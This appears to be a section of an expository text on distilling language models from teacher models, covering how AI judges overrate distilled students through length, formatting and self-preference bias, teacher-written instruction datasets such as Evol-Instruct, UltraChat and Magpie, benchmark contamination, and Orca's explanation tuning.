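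How much data a student needs depends on its size and the task. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with models of similar size trained on about 1,000 reasoning examples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 81.8% and the model trained on fewer examples scored 42.6%. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 91.4% and 87.0% on MATH, but 83.3% and 36.7% on the harder AIME problems. Some of the students started from different models, so data volume may not explain all of the difference. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B trained on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed versions trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems. Gudibande and colleagues had similarly written that imitation can replace costly human-written data if the base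 model is strong enough.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of model size and answer format. They had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 1.3 million prompts twice, once directly and once with its reasoning written out, and trained students of five sizes on each set. With direct answers, the score on open-ended mathematics rose from 17.7 for the smallest student (0.5 billion parameters) to 53.6 for the largest (14 billion). The training data were the same, so the difference came from the base models. With written reasoning, the largest student scored 74.7 on open-ended mathematics and 90.4 on general multiple-choice questions, compared with the teacher's 92.1 and 95.4. A large distilled dataset can thus bring a student close to a much larger teacher on some tests, which Gudibande and colleagues' broad imitation did not do.

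*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang et al., 2026) examines what students learn from this data. A teacher wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 solutions with correct final answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Students trained only on the wrong solutions improved at mathematics 94.7% as much as those trained on the correct ones. Larger students improved about as much from problems their base models could already solve as from a random selection. Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and following a long argument through. That is closer to style than to factual knowledge, but it makes a student considerably better at mathematics.

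Kim and colleagues distinguish between accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and capability, the chance of at least one correct answer in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training can therefore raise accuracy greatly by making rare correct answers common, without enabling the model to solve anything new. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in a student trained only on problems that its base model could sometimes solve. One of DeepSeek's students improved in both accuracy and the range of problems it could solve, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in its training data. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in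 LLMs* (2025) also found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model could solve problems its base model could not, but attributes this to new reasoning patterns. DeepSeek's students differed from Kim and colleagues' in the amount of training data as well as its content, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

For factual recall, the 2023 finding has held up better. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested four of DeepSeek's students and the distilled Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. Average accuracy fell in every case:

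| Starting model | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.0% | 46.0% |

Yao and colleagues used an AI judge that accepted equivalent answers, such as another name for the same country, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain the drop. Most of the declines are small, and the training data focused on reasoning tasks, so few examples would have taught new facts. The training method may also matter, since four models trained with reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning all did better on both tests than their non-reasoning counterparts. This gives some support to the objection that Gudibande and colleagues had tried only one method.

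Generated text can teach a small model many new facts, as *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) showed. The researchers had models generate study material from source documents and then trained on it. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens of this material, based on Wikipedia, outperformed models with hundreds of billions of parameters on factual questions. But its training set was more than 6,000 times as large as the one in Gudibande and colleagues' largest experiment, and the facts came from the documents instead of a teacher model's memory.

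## How AI judges can overrate distilled models

A developer can have an AI judge score a single answer by giving it the question, the answer and a list of criteria. For a comparison, the developer gives the judge two answers, marked A and B, and it names the better one. The order of the answers can change the verdict, so careful developers run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time.

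The judge usually has no answer key, so features of the text that have little to do with quality can affect its verdict. Distillation teaches a student to answer well, but it also makes the student's text resemble the teacher's. If the judge is the teacher or a closely related model, and it prefers that kind of text, it will give the student a higher score even when the student's answers are no better.

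Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged this risk for Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's ratings and was also scored on chat by GPT-4. They said the main limitation of their study was that GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it" and towards long answers that may be wrong.

### Length

Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving the same models different instructions on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Some of this gap could reflect quality, since a short answer may leave out something useful.

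*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds no content. Gemini 2.5 Flash padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and five judges compared each padded answer with the original. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Length bias varied by judge. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the judges compared complete answers with truncated versions, all five picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

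Length-controlled win rates correct for this bias after the judging. Dubois and colleagues model the probability p that the judge prefers model m's answer to baseline b's on instruction x:

p = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term compares the two models' general strength. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in d has less effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction.

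Suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted win rate is 68%. Setting the length term to zero returns it to 50%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted predictions over all instructions.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. One open model based on Mistral, whose answers were almost twice as long as GPT-4's, led GPT-4 by 34.9% to 23.6% before the correction and trailed by 30.0% to 38.1% after it.

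Dubois and colleagues did not correct for a judge's preference for lists or for its own outputs, but they note that developers could add terms for these. Without such terms, a judge's preference for its student's style would raise θₘ, the term meant to capture the student's quality. The length correction can also unfairly lower the score of an answer that is longer because it covers more.

### Formatting

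To measure the effect of formatting, Soumik prepared 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score was the share of verdicts favoring markdown minus the share favoring prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

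Some preference for markdown may be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read. But on 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This is a wide gap, although the human sample is small.

Student models readily learn a teacher's formatting. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA learned to use lists much as ChatGPT did. With most of the judges Soumik tested, that change alone could win comparisons. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced this bias but did not remove it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

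### Text that resembles the judge's own

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. The measure of bias is

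average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight judges showed this bias, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Showing the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so it does not depend on a visible name.

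The effect extends to other models in a judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families compare answers, with no judge seeing its own. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges. The judges also gave each token of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave to other text. Adding this difference to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. This correlation is consistent with judges favoring text that they could easily have written. Distillation trains a student to produce text that its teacher could easily have written.

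There is also evidence that researchers have overestimated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) measured how often judges voted for their own answers when those answers were wrong or inferior, then replaced them with another model's inferior answers to the same questions. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, so most of it came from judges' difficulty with hard questions. Some judges still showed a real bias. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to MMLU questions 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

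Such uncertainty cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because a judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. Writing style is a more likely cause. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style by having ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list and then rate one another's choices. The judges showed no overall preference for their own choices once the researchers controlled for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished between choices.

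### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges related to the model that wrote a student's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two base models on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions.

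For each student, Li and colleagues took the win rate according to its own teacher, W_own, and the win rate according to the other student's teacher, W_other. With A as the average of the two, the leakage is

(W_own − A) / A

The preference leakage score averages this over the two students in a pair. If each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. A better student wins more often with both judges, which does not by itself produce a positive score.

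| Teachers that also served as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two sides are symmetrical, a score of 23.6% means that a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. The last row shows that leakage does not always appear. The score only compares two judges, so it would not reflect a bias that GPT-4o and Llama share.

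Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and teacher, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. When the judges were close relatives of the teachers, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, the score fell to 8.9%. With older relatives, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 2.8%. The score was higher when the teacher was itself a student of the judge, at 19.3% or 22.3% depending on whether the prompts were reused.

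The training method also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the students learned from human-written answers and the teachers only supplied preferences between responses. This suggests that GPT-4's bias inflated Zephyr's scores less than it would inflate those of a student trained directly on GPT-4's answers, though Li and colleagues did not test Zephyr.

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had left recognizable traces in the students' writing. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Neutralizing the style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the format cut it to 9.8%.

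### How to evaluate a distilled assistant

A developer can avoid much of this by choosing unrelated judges. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. That rule is too narrow for a distilled student. It would let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, even though GPT-4o is the judge most likely to favor that model. The developer should also exclude the teacher, other models in its family, and any model known to have learned from it. This is not always possible, because many companies do not disclose their training data.

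The same applies to a judge that supplied training signals. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and another for evaluation. If developers can't avoid using related judges, they can estimate the bias and adjust for it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three judges, does this with a regression. The regression showed that judges were somewhat less likely to rate a response from their own model family as unacceptable, so safety scores can be too favorable for the same reason as helpfulness scores.

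Small biases can decide a close comparison. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family effect of 6.7 points, while the median gap between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points. They also found that their judges reversed 55.4% of verdicts when the answers swapped places, so they recommend judging each pair in both orders and reporting how the results change with the choice of judges. A varied panel of judges does not cancel a bias most of its members share, such as the preference for markdown. Soumik advises giving all answers the same formatting before judging.

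Using a more capable judge does not reliably reduce self-preference bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers and found that stronger models were often no less biased. Having judges compare answers on separate dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference.

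The evidence on whether rubrics (written grading criteria) reduce this bias is mixed. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with five broad criteria as with none. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges from two families showed no preference for their own family's answers, but the test included only one model per family, so it could not rule the bias out. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested small models as dental hygiene coaches, also found no clear preference among judges for their own family's students. Because the size of the bias varies this much, developers have to measure it for their own judges and task.

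When tasks have checkable answers, scoring them with a program or answer key avoids the problem. Even with AI judges, Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematical questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's accuracy on tasks with checkable answers before relying on its verdicts, and directing human review to the kinds of question it gets wrong.

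Evaluating open-ended answers in a specialized field also requires expert raters who do not know which model wrote each answer, since crowd workers can miss confidently stated errors. Each answer needs more than one expert. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two researchers in language technology gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their physician review, so their results show that GPT-5.6 Sol and the other judges disagree about its medical answers, but not which ranking physicians would support.

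## Teacher-written instruction datasets, from Evol-Instruct to OpenHermes

Alpaca's instructions were mostly short and simple, and Vicuna's prompts came only from users who chose to share their conversations. Other developers tried to have models write prompts that were harder, more varied or closer to what users ask. Many used GPT models as judges, so scores on tests with fixed answers, such as GSM8K and HumanEval, are more reliable evidence.

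### Making instructions harder with Evol-Instruct

Evol-Instruct is a method for rewriting simple instructions into harder ones. In *WizardLM*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied it to Alpaca's 52,000 instructions in four rounds. In each round, they had ChatGPT rewrite every instruction using a prompt chosen at random from a set of six.

Five of the prompts ask ChatGPT to make an instruction more complex by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding input data such as a table or code. ChatGPT must make the instruction only "a bit harder" and add no more than 10 to 20 words, because the researchers expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm generalization. The sixth prompt asks for a new instruction in the same domain, on a rarer topic but of similar length and difficulty.

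Suppose the original instruction is "Why do leaves change color?" Three rounds might go as follows:

1. Deepening: "Why do leaves change color in autumn, and why do some trees turn red while others turn yellow?"
2. Adding constraints: the same question, followed by "Answer in under 100 words for a ten-year-old, without using the word 'chlorophyll'."
3. Branching to a new topic: "Why are many deep-sea animals red, although almost no red light reaches them? Answer in under 100 words for a ten-year-old, without using the word 'wavelength'."

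After each rewrite, ChatGPT answers the new instruction. The researchers discard the rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the original.
- The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which often means that the model struggled to respond.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The instruction repeats wording from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt".

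The old version then goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

The researchers ended up with about 250,000 instructions. Four rounds of rewriting 52,000 instructions can add at most 208,000, for a total of 260,000, so the checks seem to have rejected only about one rewrite in twenty. They catch failed rewrites, but not wrong answers or confused questions. For example, one sample instruction in *WizardLM* asks how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound cannot travel.

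### What harder instructions did for WizardLM

To match the size of Vicuna's dataset, Xu, Sun and colleagues drew 70,000 examples at random and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them to produce WizardLM. They also retrained Alpaca on 70,000 instructions like its original ones, with new answers from ChatGPT. WizardLM and this version of Alpaca therefore had the same base model, teacher and number of examples, and differed mainly in their instructions.

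| Model | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B (retrained) | 46.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 4.78 |
| Vicuna-13B | 50.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 6.21 |
| WizardLM-13B | 52.9 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 6.35 |
| ChatGPT | 70.0 | 48.1 | 80.8 | 7.94 |

WizardLM's gains over Alpaca in programming and mathematics are large and were measured without an AI judge. Harder instructions probably also drew longer answers that showed more of the working, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Ten annotators also ranked WizardLM above Alpaca and Vicuna in a blind comparison on 218 real-world instructions.

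In another experiment, the researchers held the amount of data constant by training a separate model on about 52,000 examples from each round, including the original instructions. ChatGPT rated the later rounds more difficult, and GPT-4 and human raters largely agreed. The students' average score on nine benchmarks rose with the difficulty.

Using all 250,000 examples raised the average only from 59.0 to 60.3. Starting from ShareGPT instructions instead of Alpaca's raised the average to 61.9 but lowered the GSM8K score from 37.2 to 31.5. Xu, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 instructions from each source and found that math made up 4.3% of the ShareGPT sample and 11.8% of the Alpaca sample. Rewriting instructions makes the existing topics harder, but it doesn't necessarily fill gaps in the starting set.

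The method also worked when Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model, replaced ChatGPT in rewriting the instructions. The student averaged 56.3, compared with Vicuna's 54.6. A student trained on 70,000 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of conventional language tasks, beat WizardLM on MMLU (54.9) but did much worse at chat, with only 2.86 on MT-Bench.

### UltraChat and its repeated errors

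Evol-Instruct produces single instructions. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million whole conversations generated without human users. One copy of ChatGPT played the user and another played the assistant.

The first message largely determines what a conversation is about, so the researchers put most of their effort into varying it. They used three kinds of opening:

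- **Questions about the world.** ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those. It also wrote questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that Wikipedia mentions most often.
- **Requests for new writing.** ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 types of text, and the researchers sent about 80% of them back for more detail.
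- **Work on existing text.** ChatGPT wrote five instructions, such as requests to summarize or translate, for each of a set of passages from the web.

When the simulated user saw only the conversation so far, it tended to start answering like an assistant. To prevent this, the researchers gave it prompts describing different user personalities and, for writing tasks, reminders of the conversation's purpose. They also removed excessively polite messages such as "Thank you".

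UltraChat conversations average 1,467 tokens, compared with 91 for Alpaca examples. UltraChat's topics are more varied than Alpaca's but slightly less varied than those of GPT4All, which took its prompts from public sources, as measured by the average similarity between examples. ChatGPT scored a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on UltraChat at 9.02 out of 10 and Vicuna at 8.96. This is weak evidence that UltraChat produced a better student, because the difference is tiny and ChatGPT was also the student's teacher.

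When Tunstall and colleagues trained an early version of Zephyr on the whole dataset, the student often used incorrect capitalization. It also opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Both problems came from the training data.

About 5% of the dataset had capitalization or similar errors, which would have been hard to notice by reading a few conversations and became obvious only in the student. The team corrected them with automatic rules, then filtered the conversations for helpfulness and removed the unwanted responses. About 200,000 conversations remained, or 14% of the original.

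### OpenHermes as a pooled collection

By late 2023, a developer could build a large collection from public datasets without generating anything new. Teknium's *OpenHermes-7B* describes a pool of 242,000 entries, mostly written by GPT-4. Its sources include the 70,000 WizardLM examples, GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, role-play and programming datasets, and conversations on specialist subjects. The WizardLM answers came from ChatGPT, so the pool mixes at least two teachers. Teknium filtered out refusals, disclaimers and responses containing "As an AI", and Zephyr's developers removed similar phrases.

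A later version, OpenHermes 2.5, grew to about a million entries. Willison's *teknium/OpenHermes-2.5* describes the public release as a two-gigabyte file of prompts, responses and some longer conversations. According to a description of the model hosted by FriendliAI, programming instructions made up an estimated 7% to 14% of the data. The student's HumanEval score rose from 43% in the previous release to 50.7%. Several benchmarks unrelated to programming also improved, but the score on BigBench, a broad set of reasoning tasks, fell. The developer credits the programming data for the gains, but other changes between the two releases could also have contributed.

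### Drawing instructions out of an aligned model with Magpie

The earlier methods all need a starting point, such as seed tasks, a list of topics or real users' questions. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed this need by using the format of a chat model's input. The input normally consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct only the first marker.

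The model then continued the text, and the most natural continuation was a user's question. Once it had finished the question, the researchers added the marker for the assistant's turn, and the same model wrote an answer. Repeating this gives a different question each time, because the model samples its tokens at random.

The reason this works is not obvious. Developers often leave the user's words out of the loss, as LMSYS did for Vicuna, so the model has had no direct training in writing them. Magpie still produced good questions from such models, and its developers suspect that the models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they saw. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) used the same kind of opening to extract fine-tuning data from OLMo 2, whose 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. Some of Magpie's questions may therefore be close copies of the teacher's own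 training examples.

The method is cheap. Generating three million examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model cost about $360, or $0.12 per thousand, and generating a million with the 70-billion-parameter model cost about $1,100. Developers can steer the topic or language with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. For longer conversations, they add another user marker after each answer. As with UltraChat, the model sometimes stopped acting as the user, so the researchers used a system prompt to reinforce that role.

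They then selected examples using measures including similarity to other instructions, a reward model's score for the answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ratings of quality and difficulty. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful.

### How the datasets compare on one base model

Xu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3-8B, on Magpie and on earlier public datasets. One of these datasets, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

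| Training data | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 5.1% | 42.9% |
| UltraChat (filtered) | 208,000 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 50.6% |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243,000 | 9.9% | 4.4% | 47.2% |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 48.8% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.9% | 8.2% | 67.0% |
| Magpie-Pro (filtered) | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
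| Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% | 71.7% |

Magpie led the public datasets by a wide margin on chat, but not in mathematics. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, programming and reasoning raised the student's GSM8K score from 47.9% to 63.1%, but OpenHermes 2.5 still scored higher. Knowledge hardly depended on the dataset, since every student trained on a public dataset scored between 63% and 67% on MMLU. This fits the view that most knowledge comes from pretraining.

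Evol-Instruct's clear advantage over ShareGPT with LLaMA-13B did not appear with Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B is a stronger base model and may have gained less from training on harder instructions. The ShareGPT collections may also have differed, since later ones included answers from GPT-4. Either way, a dataset's results on one base model only weakly predict its results on another.

Comparing Magpie with another dataset from the same teacher is the most useful way to isolate the effect of the prompts. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 100,000 examples by Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca. A student trained on these examples had a win rate of 7.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0% for a student trained on 300,000 unfiltered Magpie examples. Dataset size probably explains little of the gap, because a student trained on GenQA, a synthetic dataset of 6.47 million conversations,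 reached only 9.1%.

Filtering for quality helped less consistently. It raised the win rate from 21.7% to 25.1% with the 70-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 22.0% to 22.7% with the smaller teacher, where the Arena-Hard score fell slightly. A GPT judge gave all of the chat scores, so style may explain some of these differences.

### Open mixtures in 2025 and 2026

Recent open collections combine these methods with more checks on the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, presents Dolci, the successor to the institute's Tülu 3 data. Dolci's set for ordinary chat has 2.15 million prompts, including WildChat conversations and prompts about programming, mathematics, logic puzzles and using software tools. The developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

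The open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the answers used to train Olmo's reasoning models. The developers tested the programs in these answers and kept only those that passed. They also used software to check that answers followed precise instructions, such as limits on format or length. These checks are a much stronger filter than Evol-Instruct's, but they work only where a program can check the result.

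Other filters remove traces of the teacher. The Olmo developers removed answers that mentioned other AI companies or their models' knowledge cutoff dates, repeated themselves excessively, or contained many Chinese characters or Chinese political values in the reasoning. They also cut back on irrelevant prompts, such as requests to generate images and the many simple greetings.

To measure what each type of prompt contributes, they started with a mix of 100,000 examples, added one category at a time and fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on the result. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

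| Added category | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 61.7 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| WildChat | 19.2 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 30.9 |
| Precise instructions | 5.5 | 74.1 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 30.7 |
| Mathematics | 5.4 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming | 5.8 | 57.3 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 28.7 |
| Safety | 6.8 | 56.0 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 27.0 |

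Most categories mainly improved the test closest to them, and several made another test worse. Only WildChat substantially improved chat performance. A broad mixture therefore covers more skills, but the results do not show that variety is valuable in itself, because each addition also increased the amount of data.

In a separate experiment with reasoning models, replacing the programming examples in the starting mix with programming examples from NVIDIA lowered the HumanEval score from 35.4 to 22.6 and the average from 39.2 to 34.5. The two sets differed in both prompts and answers, so the experiment shows that quality within a subject matters, but not whether the prompts or the answers made the difference. More good answers also do not always help. After the developers had fine-tuned their reasoning model on Dolci, further fine-tuning on answers from the capable Qwen3-32B made it worse.

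Developers now reuse such collections across models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used Dolci's chat data unchanged for a model with a different architecture. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pooled much more data than OpenHermes, combining 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets without generating any new answers. The teachers behind those datasets include DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi-K2, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS and several Qwen3 models.

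Example counts are a poor guide to what such a mixture teaches. Mathematics and programming by autonomous agents made up 18.8% of the Rufus-Air examples but 49.1% of the tokens that counted toward the loss, because their answers were long.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the 106-billion-parameter base model of GLM-4.5-Air, which is much larger than the usual student. Their model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2% for the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 68.2%, below the official assistant's 73.9%. Fine-tuning on public teacher-written data can thus work as well as a company's own fine-tuning in some subjects, at least with a strong base model.

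Pooling datasets also spreads a teacher's quirks. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each wrote answers for several of the 17 datasets, so the same quirk could enter the mixture more than once. The stock phrases that troubled Zephyr's developers are still a problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) collected 15,001 public examples of tool use, some from a Hermes dataset. Its cleaned version leaves out 1,751 of the 15,001 examples because they contained standard refusal phrases.

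### Benchmark questions in the training data

A teacher-written dataset can contain questions from the tests later used to evaluate the student. The student may then score well by remembering the answers. Developers usually guard against this by searching the dataset for word sequences that also appear in the tests. The Olmo developers removed a training example if it contained at least half of a test question's 8-word sequences, ignoring generic phrases and strings of mathematical symbols.

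This catches exact copies but can miss slightly altered ones. A 20-word question contains 13 overlapping sequences of eight words. Changing only the tenth word alters eight of them and leaves five (38%) intact, so the example would pass the filter.

Chang and colleagues therefore also checked mathematics and science tests by comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, and reviewing the closest matches by hand. An exhaustive search for shared word sequences had found 26 matches between training examples and test questions, and this method confirmed 42 more. Most of the matches were problems from AIME 2024, copied exactly or lightly reformatted. The team removed 4,187 examples, less than 0.05% of the data, but even a few dozen copies can matter because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

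Automatic searches also produce false alarms. In *Rufus-Air*, 11,874 apparent matches with a programming benchmark came from standard testing code, and the team kept those examples. To handle such cases at scale, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses word sequences and embeddings to find possible matches, then has Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether each one is serious enough to remove.

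Contamination varies greatly between sources. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports how many examples its developers removed from each dataset, including parts of SmolTalk2, the successor to Hugging Face's SmolTalk collection. The other parts lost 0.02% or less, but the part named after Magpie lost 2,019 of 264,257 examples, or 0.76%, possibly because a model prompted with an empty user turn sometimes reproduces test questions from its own training data. A separate multilingual dataset lost 17.4% of its examples, so a developer who pools public data needs to check each source.

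## Explanations and chosen reasoning strategies in the Orca models

Evol-Instruct and Magpie focus mainly on the prompts and let the teacher answer in its usual way. For its Orca models, released in 2023, Microsoft Research changed how the teacher answered. The first Orca learned from answers in which the teacher explained its reasoning. For Orca 2, the researchers also chose a way of reasoning for each type of task, then hid that choice from the student. They wanted to fix a weakness that Gudibande and colleagues had found in imitation models, which sounded like ChatGPT without matching its ability.

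### Explanation tuning

A student learns little from a terse answer about how the teacher reached it. If a dataset gives only "42" as the answer to a word problem, the student learns to make "42" more probable after that problem, which helps little with the next one. In *Orca 2*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for explanation tuning, which elicits longer answers from the teacher.

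The developers write a set of general system prompts, or system instructions, such as "think step-by-step" and "generate detailed answers". They combine these with prompts from many different tasks and send the combinations to the teacher. Each training example is then a triple of system instruction s, prompt x and answer y. The student reads the instruction and the prompt and learns to write the answer, so the loss over N examples is the usual one with s added:

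L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | s, x)

Varying the instruction also produces more data from the same prompts. Pairing 10 instructions with 20 kinds of question can produce 200 kinds of answer.

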